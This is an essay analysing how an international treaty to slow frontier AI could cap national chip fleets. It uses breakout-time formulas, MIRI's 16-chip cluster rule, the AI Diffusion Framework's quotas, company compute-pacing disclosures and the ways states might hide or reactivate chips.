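Plan A would prepare the response before any country leaves the treaty. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, chips in data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. In principle, a government could then decide and respond with a single command. But each government could also switch off much of the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, so both would have a strong motive to find a secret way around the software.

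The plan therefore adds a physical safeguard. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the principle as making progress reversible, so that computing built after the deal does not outlast it. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there for long. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its machines as it left so that the other couldn't seize them.

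The plan puts data centres at exposed sites near the rival's territory to give their owner the best reason to destroy them itself, without anyone dropping a bomb. If they were further away, the two sides might fight over them, one side might capture and hold some, or both might decide that destroying them wasn't worth it.

Each side would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage". The reserves would be smaller than the fleets they replaced and would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal. They might also include chips that could run only a particular safe model, built permanently into the hardware. Without reserves, a government would probably hesitate to destroy its data centres, because it would lose most of its AI.

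### The danger of a larger stock

One Plan A author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years, which is nearly 7% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A co-author estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. The co-author considers a breakdown the greater risk overall, because it is much more likely than a successful covert project and only slightly less bad.

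Given those odds, adding chips during the slowdown looks reckless. If the deal fails after eight years of construction, the race resumes with far more computing power than when it stopped, so each side's breakout time is shorter. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post who had worked on the project proposed heavily restricting the chip supply instead. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. The commenter thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. One of the plan's authors replied that this was among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

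The plan's co-author calls the extra chips "dry tinder" and concedes that a collapse could easily leave the world worse off than if nobody had slowed down. The co-author still defends building them, arguing that AI has to improve somewhat during the slowdown so that researchers can study more capable systems and use them for safety work. The co-author would rather get that improvement from more chips than from better algorithms, because covert projects could copy the algorithms, whereas inspectors can watch and guard chips. More computing also lets developers choose safer methods that are less efficient.

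That answer is persuasive only if the destruction works. It is much weaker if governments insist on building at home, where a rival can't easily reach the machines and the owner has strong reasons to keep them. Building abroad also doesn't address the chips that existed before the deal. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. At the useful rate assumed earlier, they could do 10^28 FLOP, one of the possible breakout thresholds, in about a day and a half. A reserve of two million H100e, 1% of that stock, would take about 145 days, still less than 180. The two governments would have to agree to fall back on reserves that small, and then do so when they stopped trusting each other.

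## From breakout threshold to fleet-size limit

Once the parties have agreed on a breakout threshold and a warning time, they can calculate how many chips a state may keep. The calculation is the division that the Iran negotiators used, with chips in place of centrifuges and an extra term for the time a state needs before it can start training:

breakout time = preparation time + threshold ÷ (training-equivalent H100e × useful FLOP/s per H100e)

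Preparation time runs from the decision to break the treaty to the first day of the forbidden run, and includes tasks such as reconnecting racks. Chips with a working restriction to inference already count for less in the total of training-equivalent H100e.

A fleet is small enough if its breakout time exceeds the warning time. Rearranging the formula gives the largest fleet that passes:

largest fleet in H100e = threshold ÷ (useful FLOP/s per H100e × (warning time − preparation time))

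If preparation alone took longer than the warning time, the treaty would need no cap, because the other parties could respond before training began.

### A limit of 1.6 million H100e

As an illustration (the figures come from none of the proposals), suppose the parties choose a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, the value that left a 2.3% risk under the most confident assumptions considered earlier. They allow 180 days of warning, or 1.56×10^7 seconds, and assume that a state could start training immediately. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100e, the limit is:

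10^28 FLOP ÷ (4×10^14 FLOP/s × 1.56×10^7 s) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

A fleet of 1.6 million H100e would cost about $50 billion at 2025 prices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100e at about 10 megawatts, so the whole fleet would draw about 1.6 gigawatts. It could repeat GPT-4's training in about nine hours. The treaty would allow a fleet this large only because 10^28 FLOP is nearly 500 times GPT-4's training compute.

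The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Largest fleet |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 million H100e |
| Threshold doubles to 2×10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million |
| Threshold halves to 5×10^27 FLOP | 0.8 million |
| Warning time doubles to 360 days | 0.8 million |
| Warning time halves to 90 days | 3.2 million |
| Useful rate doubles to 8×10^14 FLOP/s | 0.8 million |
| Useful rate halves to 2×10^14 FLOP/s | 3.2 million |
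| Preparation takes 30 days | 1.9 million |
| Preparation takes 60 days | 2.4 million |
| Preparation takes 120 days | 4.8 million |

Doubling the threshold, the warning time or the useful rate changes the limit by a factor of two, so the least certain input matters most. That input is the threshold, for which estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, while engineers can estimate the useful rate to within a factor of two or three. If two governments agreed on the other inputs but one set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the other at 10^30, their limits would be 16,000 and 160 million H100e.

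Smaller errors also compound if they are all in the same direction. If the true threshold were 5×10^27 FLOP, the warning time 240 days and the useful rate 6×10^14 FLOP/s, the safe fleet would be about 400,000 H100e, a quarter of the original limit.

The limit could be stricter than necessary if very large training runs use chips less efficiently. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) used a simulator to find the most efficient setups for such runs. With most of the technology of the time, utilisation began to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, so a state might not get 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s from every chip in a run that big. But negotiators would be unwise to allow extra chips because of this result, since it is theoretical (a real test would take millions of chips) and better hardware would shift the point at which utilisation falls.

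The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same size during the breakout. If it instead doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would do as much computing in 180 days as a fixed fleet does in about 258, and the safe starting size would drop to 1.1 million H100e. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this problem by allowing the United States and China to limit the world's yearly production of AI chips. Under such a limit, factories could replace ageing chips and expand the stock modestly, but not build up the capacity for a rapid breakout.

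Preparation time differs from the other inputs because each extra day raises the limit by more than the day before. Going from 30 to 60 days adds half a million chips, while going from 120 to 150 adds 4.8 million, doubling the limit to 9.6 million. Every government would therefore have a reason to claim that its chips were slow to mobilise, and there is little evidence for checking such claims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists as open questions how long a state would need to build a covert data centre and how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to the H100.

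Commercial experience gives a rough idea of the preparation time for a state that starts with nothing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. A state that already has its full allowance in working data centres can skip both steps. It could also write the training software and collect the data in advance without doing anything inspectors would notice. Preparation time should count only if other states would see the preparation or if nobody could do it beforehand, so the illustration sets it to zero.

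### MIRI's 16-chip rule

Scher and colleagues limit each unmonitored cluster to 16 H100e, instead of limiting a state's total. The time such a cluster would need to reach the draft's run limit follows from the same division:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3×10^7 s ≈ 2 years

MIRI gives the run time as 730 days, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, or about 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, the run would take five years, as calculated earlier.

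The shorter figure applies under MIRI's draft, which counts 8-bit operations in full. But the same assumption would reduce the state-wide limit from 1.6 million H100e to about 640,000. That is a larger change than doubling the warning time would cause, so the parties would have to agree on how the threshold counts low-precision operations before they negotiated fleet limits.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because a cluster that size would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training runs begins, so people could still do small-scale training without supervision. Very few individuals own that many H100s, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect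 the search to become difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, yet the draft says the limit might have to fall to eight.

One online critic of the draft thought a limit of 16 H100s was a bit too low. The largest training runs had used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought a limit was safe enough if an unmonitored cluster would need about 50 years to match them. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that gives a limit of about 64 H100s. The critic added that a cluster that small wouldn't have enough memory for such a run anyway.

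The arithmetic is correct, but it is for a training run 500 times larger than the one MIRI wants to prevent. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take the cluster four years instead of 2,000, or two years with 8-bit training. A 64-chip cluster, also using 8-bit training, would finish in six months. A member of the MIRI team gave a similar reply, saying that the difference between the two thresholds largely explains the disagreement. Anyone who thinks a 16-chip limit is too low is therefore objecting to the limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks small for a 50-year period, since Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which algorithms would improve tenfold in about two years.

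Another reason to keep the limit low is that someone might combine several permitted clusters to train one model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses several responses, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower size limit and investigation by intelligence agencies. The draft treaty already limits each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. But lowering the size limit further would make the search for chips harder and more intrusive.

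Other proposals also pair a limit on training compute with a limit on speed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running an AI. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training limit in 116 days. A 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, which Koopmanschap and Barten include in a comparison of eight proposals, has the same training limit but a tenth of the speed limit, so reaching the training limit would take a little over three years. MIRI's two years falls between them, although its training limit is a thousand times lower. However, a speed limit on each cluster doesn't restrict a state's total computing speed unless the treaty also controls how many clusters the state can use.

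### Capping every chip

The simplest design applies the limit to all of a state's chips, whatever they are used for. Inspectors would have to count the chips and, as under any other design, look for hidden ones. They wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing, so a government could accept inspections without exposing its companies' software or its own secrets.

A cap on all chips also counts every chip in full, including those under restrictions that the state could later remove. A fleet of 1.6 million H100e would therefore need 180 days to reach the threshold even if the inspectors left.

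The limit would greatly reduce the computing power available for using AI. Chipmakers have already sold more than 15 million H100e, which together could do 10^28 FLOP in about 19 days. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029. A state that owned half of them would have to give up more than 98% of its chips, including nearly all those used to answer customers' questions.

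To satisfy the formula, the state would have to destroy its surplus chips or put them beyond its own reach. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power down or disconnect their chips while inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would not be enough, because the owners could switch the chips back on, and Barnett notes that it would also end the economic benefits of using them.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a related policy, a ban on new data centres in the United States. Writing for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, they argue that the ban doesn't address the risk directly and still allows companies to build dangerous AI. This is a good objection to freezing the fleet at its present size, which is already too large for the illustrative threshold. It is weaker against a limit based on breakout time, which restricts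 how fast anyone could build the dangerous system. But their complaint that a ban is indirect still partly applies to such a limit, because it would remove millions of chips that nobody intended to use for training.

### Capping only unmonitored chips

Under MIRI's draft, a state could own any number of chips as long as its larger clusters were in monitored facilities. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors might, for example, need to be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any site within 12 hours. Large data centres could remain privately owned. A firm with a small cluster above the limit might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

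Little lawful use would be lost if inspectors could tell inference from training. If they couldn't, the draft would require the owners to switch the chips off, and almost as much lawful use would be lost as under a cap on all chips. Scher and colleagues also considered banning the production of new AI chips, which would leave fewer opportunities to divert chips. They decided against it because the chips have many uses besides developing stronger AI.

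Verifying the draft would take far more than counting chips, because inspectors would have to check what millions of chips were doing and find every cluster above 16 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the size limit falls. Satellites can reliably pick out facilities of about 10,000 H100e, but a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could register their clusters in stages, starting with those above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and then those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide the smaller clusters.

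Koopmanschap and Barten regard chips inside monitored facilities as an easier problem, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point if other methods fail. That works against a company that breaks the rules, but not against a government that has decided to leave the treaty and controls both the building and its power supply. With 10 million monitored H100e, such a government could do 10^28 FLOP in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of a forceful response to fill this gap, so the design needs a response much faster than the 180 days in the illustration.

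The design also depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, points out that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even the small clusters that the 16-chip rule does not cover. Scher and Thiergart think that controlling all the relevant chips would be very difficult even if the model needed more than 64 of the best ones to run. If it could run on consumer hardware, they think control would probably be infeasible.

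### Letting a monitored fleet grow

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would restrict use the least, because companies would keep building data centres and running AI services throughout the slowdown. In Gan's summary of the verified pause, each country would declare its computing power and open its research, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Training would happen only in audited clusters.

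A growing fleet soon exceeds any limit based on a fixed breakout time. If a state started with 1.6 million H100e and doubled its fleet every six months, its breakout time would fall from 180 days to 45 after one year and to less than three after three years. After three and a half years, the fleet would exceed 200 million H100e. To keep satisfying the formula, the other parties would have to halve the warning time they need every six months, which no inspectorate or government could do for long.

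Gan's model shows how growth could also make monitoring too expensive. A country that is tempted to cheat weighs the gain from overtaking its rival against the chance of being caught in time. As growth shortens the time a cheat needs to catch up, the monitors must find violations at a higher rate. In Gan's example, deterrence requires this many findings per month:

required rate = 0.383 ÷ (months available to detect and respond)

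At the start of the pause, a rival has 12 months, and the required rate is about 0.032. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because monitoring would then cost the country more than it gains from cooperating. The required rate reaches 0.056 when the time available drops to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never agree to it if monitoring cost twice as much. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

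These dates are only illustrative, like Gan's other figures. A more serious problem is that deterrence in the model doesn't require catching most cheats. At the minimum rate, a country that broke the agreement at the start would have a 68% chance of getting away with it, and even at the highest rate the countries would pay for, the chance would be about 51%. Those odds might be acceptable in a dispute over market share, but hardly in a treaty meant to prevent even one superintelligence.

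Under the breakout formula, a treaty can permit a fleet as large as Plan A's only if preparation is slow. A state with 100 million H100e could do 10^28 FLOP in about three days, so 180 days of warning would require restrictions that keep its chips unusable for large-scale training for the other 177, even after the state has expelled the inspectors. Physically removing the fast networks might achieve this if replacement equipment took as long to buy as chips, for which Epoch AI gives half a year. But the state could store replacements in advance, so inspectors would have to track network equipment as carefully as the chips. If they missed a warehouse of cables and switches, they could overestimate the breakout time by almost six months, even with an accurate chip count.

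## Dividing the allowance between states and uses

The limit of 1.6 million H100e is the most that any one state could hold without being able to reach 10^28 FLOP in 180 days. It is the same for every state, because a given number of chips trains a model equally fast anywhere. But the parties could allow some states fewer chips, and governments would argue over which ones. Each state would then have to divide its allowance among research, customers, the armed forces and other uses of AI chips.

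### Shares between states

Equal ceilings are the easiest rule to defend, and arms control treaties have used them before. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, as Scher and colleagues note in their commentary. The two arsenals were similar in size, so both sides had to give up about the same amount to meet equal limits.

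AI fleets are much less evenly matched. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI computing at about 11%, citing Epoch AI. Applied to the 15 million H100e that chipmakers have sold, those shares would give the United States about 11 million and China about 1.65 million. These estimates are rough because one source counts clusters by location and the other counts electrical power. An equal ceiling of 1.6 million would require the United States to give up about 85% of its chips and China almost none.

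Dividing the chips in proportion to existing stocks would preserve the American lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts that lead at roughly ten to one and recommends that American policymakers manage the ratio deliberately. But a ratio alone doesn't limit breakout. With 16 million H100e against China's 1.6 million, the United States could reach 10^28 FLOP in 18 days. If the treaty kept the ratio and capped the larger fleet at 1.6 million H100e, China would get 160,000 and its breakout time would be about five years.

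China would be unlikely to accept shares based on existing chip stocks for long. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. It worked at first, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of ships, but many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio and Japan left the system in 1936. Such shares also reward any state that rushes to buy chips before the talks begin, so the parties would need to choose a baseline date in the past.

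Shares could instead follow population or national income. The table uses rounded figures for both and scales each rule so that the state with the largest share gets 1.6 million H100e.

| Rule | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ceilings | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Existing stock, at ten to one | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| Size of economy | 1.6 million | about 1 million |
| Population | about 400,000 | just under 1.6 million |

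Under a division by population, India would have the largest share, far more than it could use soon. It might sell the unused part, as countries do with emission permits. The United States could then buy enough to return to 1.6 million, so a rule based on population would mostly move money to populous countries. No sale could take a buyer above the ceiling, because that would shorten its breakout time.

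All these rules assume that each state would break out alone. Two allies that pooled 1.6 million H100e each would have a breakout time of about 90 days. The United States and the 18 partners it treated as its closest allies in 2025 would together need less than ten days. A careful treaty would therefore limit the compute of alliances as well as of individual states, and the members of each alliance would have to divide a single allowance.

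Scher and colleagues avoid most of this dispute because their draft sets no national quotas. Members may buy chips freely if inspectors can track them, while sales to non-members face a presumption of denial. But selling chipmaking machines, even between members, would require the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

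### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework

The closest precedent for national chip quotas is an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without limit, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. The rest, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia, got quotas.

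BIS set these quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 whether it works on 16-bit numbers or on 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, so using TPP avoids much of the argument over which number format to use when comparing chips. But a fleet that switches to 8-bit training does twice as many operations per second, and a treaty that measured fleets in TPP would have to allow for this when setting its threshold in FLOP.

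The main limits, as given in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), were these:

| Buyer | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| A country in the middle group | 49,901 H100e in total through 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the United States |
| A company placing small orders there | about 1,700 H100e a year without a licence |
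| An approved company from the middle group | about 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| An approved company from the United States or a close ally | no fixed number, but at least 75% of its AI computing in the allied group and at most 7% in any one middle-group country |

CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. At the useful rate assumed here, a country using its full quota could have done that much training in about 58 days. The quota therefore did not ensure a long breakout time, and the rule depended on other conditions to keep the middle group behind. With a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, the same quota would give a breakout time of nearly 16 years.

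The small-order exemption could let buyers exceed a national quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that most orders were small enough to qualify, often from universities and hospitals, and that they would not count against the national cap. Carnegie warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies and claim the exemption for each. Thirty such companies could buy more in one year than the country's whole quota through 2027. Carnegie proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 H100e and then doubling it each year for three years. A treaty would be safer if it spared small buyers the paperwork but still counted their chips.

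A second gap came from counting chips by owner. *Silent Saboteurs* (Rhodium Group, 2025) pointed out that approved American cloud companies could install chips in a middle-group country without using its quota. Under the 7% limit, a company with 2 million H100e could have put 140,000 in one country, almost three times the national quota. Carnegie thought the limit added little to the other security requirements and recommended dropping it. That may be right if the concern is smuggling, but in a breakout the host government could seize the chips. A treaty should therefore count chips towards the allowance of the state where they are, whoever owns them.

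CSIS also objected that a fixed quota allows fewer chips as chips improve. A quota of 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 GB300s, and by 2027 perhaps 6,400 chips of that year's best design. This is a fair complaint from a country that wants to keep up with its neighbours, but it isn't a flaw in a breakout limit, because 13,000 GB300s can do as much training as 50,000 H100s and should use up as much of the allowance.

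Israel and India complained about being left out of the favoured group. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most, because its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. It also warned that countries in the middle group might build their own AI industry beyond US control, or turn to openly downloadable models from China. CSIS saw a large difference between telling countries they are unlikely to win and forbidding them to try.

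The Trump administration announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a draft that leaked in March 2026 would again have based licensing on the size of the purchase, with a lowest tier of fewer than 1,000 GB300s (about 3,800 H100e). BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it.

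The United States could impose the framework on other countries because it controlled the supply of chips. Countries must agree to sign a treaty, so those in a middle group with small quotas would have to get something in return, such as guaranteed access to computing power elsewhere.

### How a company could divide its computing

The most detailed scheme for dividing computing by use comes from a debate about companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP responded with its proposal to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of AI, including specialised tools like the protein-folding program AlphaFold. IFP argues that innovation overall need not slow down, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It also fears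 that without such a plan, a public scare would lead to cruder restrictions, such as a ban on data centres.

A company that promised to do this would have to show that it had done so, and a proposal that Dean and Larsen published on November 17, 2026 describes how. The company first logs every job its chips run, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. It links research jobs to their code and data, and to any AI agents they started. It links inference jobs to the model and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, to a transcript. The company then converts all the chip-hours to one unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories.

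| Category | What it covers | Share in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | Answering requests through websites, apps and other software | 19% |
| Customer work reused in training | Conversations that later feed into a stronger model | 2% |
| Safeguards | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | Training stronger models, testing algorithms, making data, and the internal inference that supports this | 64% |
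| Other research | Work with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spares, downtime and racks not yet in use | 7% |

The second and fourth rows together are the 66% that the company devotes to improving its models. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, that share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. They count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define, but think it is good enough if nobody can gain much capability from work that isn't counted as capabilities research.

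The company might publish the result every two weeks, with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry legal liability, first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial reporting, because executives who could be punished for a false statement would check it carefully themselves.

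The random sample is useful for catching large lies. Suppose the auditor can recognise a capabilities project from its description. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of its "other research", a sample of 30 would include at least one false entry 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled a hundredth, the sample would include no false entries about three times in four. Dean and Larsen think that more robust auditing could limit the overall error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get round the rules.

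AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, proposes minimums instead. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, the company would publish the code and results of its safety research, so competitors would benefit from anything useful it discovered. The AI Futures Project still assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's computing on them directly.

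### What changes for states

Capping the percentage of compute a company uses for capabilities research limits how fast it improves its models, but not how fast a state could break out. A company that cuts this share from 66% to 20% keeps all its chips and could switch them back within hours. The cap also weakens as fleets grow. If a company's fleet doubled every six months, 20% of it would match the original 66% after about ten months. A treaty therefore has to give each state an absolute number of chips, in H100e, and count a chip at a lower weight only if something more than a declaration prevents its use for training.

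Chips that serve customers or run safeguards can have a low use weight if they are in racks with technical restrictions on training. Chips for capabilities research and other research usually need the same fast connections as training, so they count in full. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, a state with 10 million H100e would put 2.5 million into safety research. That work is welcome, but it alone would exceed an allowance of 1.6 million.

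Idle chips are the category whose importance changes most between a company's disclosure and a treaty. They are harmless in a disclosure because they produce nothing. But a state preparing a breakout would find them the most convenient chips to use, since diverting them interrupts no work that anyone would miss. Scher and colleagues go further and would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

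An error also matters more for a state than for a company. A 6% error in a company's accounts might let it do somewhat more research than it promised. For a state with 11.2 million H100e, the same error would cover about 670,000 of them, or 42% of the allowance. The logs would be adequate for deciding how fast lawful research may go, but the breakout calculation should rely on counting chips and inspecting their connections.

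A government can deter companies from lying by jailing executives for false financial statements, but a state has little to fear from such penalties because it would have to impose them on itself. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than one government would have appointing them, and thinks both countries may have to reveal more than a domestic rule would require.

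### Carve-outs for useful work

Every government would want exceptions for work that plainly isn't aimed at superintelligence. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body would approve exceptions, such as the one for medical technology, and either the United States or China could veto them. An approved project could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or expect default approval for a smaller run that would otherwise be decided case by case. The draft also encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and materials, but restricts work on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient chips.

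These exceptions should apply only to the run limit, not to the allowance, because the chips that train a drug-discovery model can train anything else once the state breaks out. Even small exemptions from the allowance could add up. If each hospital or university had an exemption of 1,700 H100e, like the one in the Diffusion Framework, about 940 of them would total 1.6 million H100e, doubling the capacity of a state that had already used its full allowance.

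A state would then have to choose between a new research cluster for medicine and one for something else, and its ministries would fight over the choice. The advantage is that the other parties wouldn't have to judge whether a project is really medical, at least when calculating breakout time.

### Military and secret uses

Armies and intelligence agencies will not show foreign inspectors what their computers are doing. Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspection methods vary between sites. A sensitive site might rely more on automated instruments and admit foreign inspectors less often, but the technical body would still have to confirm that nobody was using it for forbidden training. They admit that states might see different rules for different sites as unfair. The greater difficulty is that any government planning to cheat would label its best data centre military.

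The allowance could solve part of this problem. A state could keep a secret site without saying what it was for, provided that every chip there counted in full. A secret military fleet of 100,000 H100e would then use as much of the allowance as 10 million inference chips with a weight of 1/100. Secret sites would leave less of the allowance for other computing, which would give governments a reason to keep them small.

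Inspectors would still need to know how many chips were inside. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent from the 1987 INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles and scan some of them, but could not enter the sites. Inspectors at an AI site might check deliveries and measure the power supply, which would at least give an upper bound on the number of chips. About 100 megawatts would be enough to power 100,000 H100e.

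The treaty can allow more secrecy if the threshold for dangerous training is higher. A hidden training run on 100,000 H100e would take almost eight years to reach 10^28 FLOP, long enough for other evidence of it to appear. The same run would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so if that amount were dangerous, no government could safely let another keep such a site closed.

### When inference chips come free

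One state's budget illustrates how these choices combine. The state's fleet is hypothetical, but the threshold is still 10^28 FLOP and the allowance is still 1.6 million H100e.

| Use | H100e | Use weight | Counted against the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Spares | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Inference for customers | 10 million | 1/100 | 100,000 |
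| Total | 11.2 million | | 1.3 million |

The state seems to be within its limit. At 1.3 million H100e, it would need about 223 days to reach the threshold, well over the 180 days of warning. It also keeps an inference fleet six times as large as the whole allowance, which makes the low weight attractive.

Now suppose that the state expels the inspectors and needs 60 days to reconnect its inference racks for training. It starts the forbidden run at once on the chips it can already use. For 60 days it trains at the counted capacity of 1.3 million H100e and completes 27% of the run. Then all 11.2 million chips become available, and the remaining 73% takes only 19 days:

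60 days + (289 million − 1.3 million × 60) H100e-days ÷ 11.2 million H100e ≈ 79 days

A single H100e would need 289 million days to do 10^28 FLOP. The state has passed the treaty's test but could break out in less than half the warning time. Even if the larger fleet worked at half the usual efficiency, the total would be only about 98 days.

Changing the other numbers in the budget helps surprisingly little.

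| Fleet | Breakout time if the restrictions hold | Breakout time if they come off after 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 223 days | 79 days |
| Inference weight improved to 1/1,000 | 239 days | 79 days |
| All research chips and spares destroyed | about 8 years | 88 days |
| Inference fleet cut to 600,000 | 240 days | 180 days |

Making the restrictions ten times more effective adds no breakout time once the state removes them. Even giving up all research computing adds only nine days, because almost all the danger comes from the inference fleet. For the state to keep 10 million inference chips with a breakout time of 180 days, the restrictions would have to take at least 174 days to reverse. Otherwise the state could keep only about 600,000 of those chips, a cut of 94%.

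For each reversible restriction, the treaty should record separately how much it slows training while in place and how long a government with its own engineers would need to undo it. Negotiators will probably focus on the slowdown, because engineers can test it on a working data centre. The time needed to undo the restriction matters more in an open breakout, but it is harder to test because the state can rehearse the process in secret.

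The state might keep more of its inference service by moving the chips abroad. If reconnecting the chips took 60 days, a country with no research chips could host about 2.4 million of them and still have a breakout time of 180 days. Four such countries could take the 9.4 million that the state would otherwise lose. This would work only if the hosts wouldn't join the breakout or pool their chips, and if the state accepted that four foreign governments would be able to switch off most of its AI.

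## Estimating the headroom and counting undeclared chips

On paper, the state in the budget above could still add chips. Before rounding, its allowance is about 1,607,000 H100e, and its declared fleet counts for 1.3 million, which leaves a margin of 307,000. That margin assumes that the declaration is complete and accurate. The state's headroom is what remains after correcting for anything it left out:

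headroom = allowance − declared load − undeclared chips − misreported use

Declared load is the weighted total of the chips a state reports. Undeclared chips count at full weight, because no restriction applies to them. Misreported use covers chips that inspectors know about but count at too low a weight, such as inference racks that still have a fast network.

Suppose the state has hidden 150,000 H100e, which reduces its headroom to 157,000. Suppose also that 1% of its 10 million inference chips could train at full speed. The treaty counts those 100,000 chips as only 1,000 H100e, so correcting the error removes another 99,000 and leaves about 58,000. Together, the hidden and miscounted chips remove about four-fifths of the original headroom without changing the declared figures.

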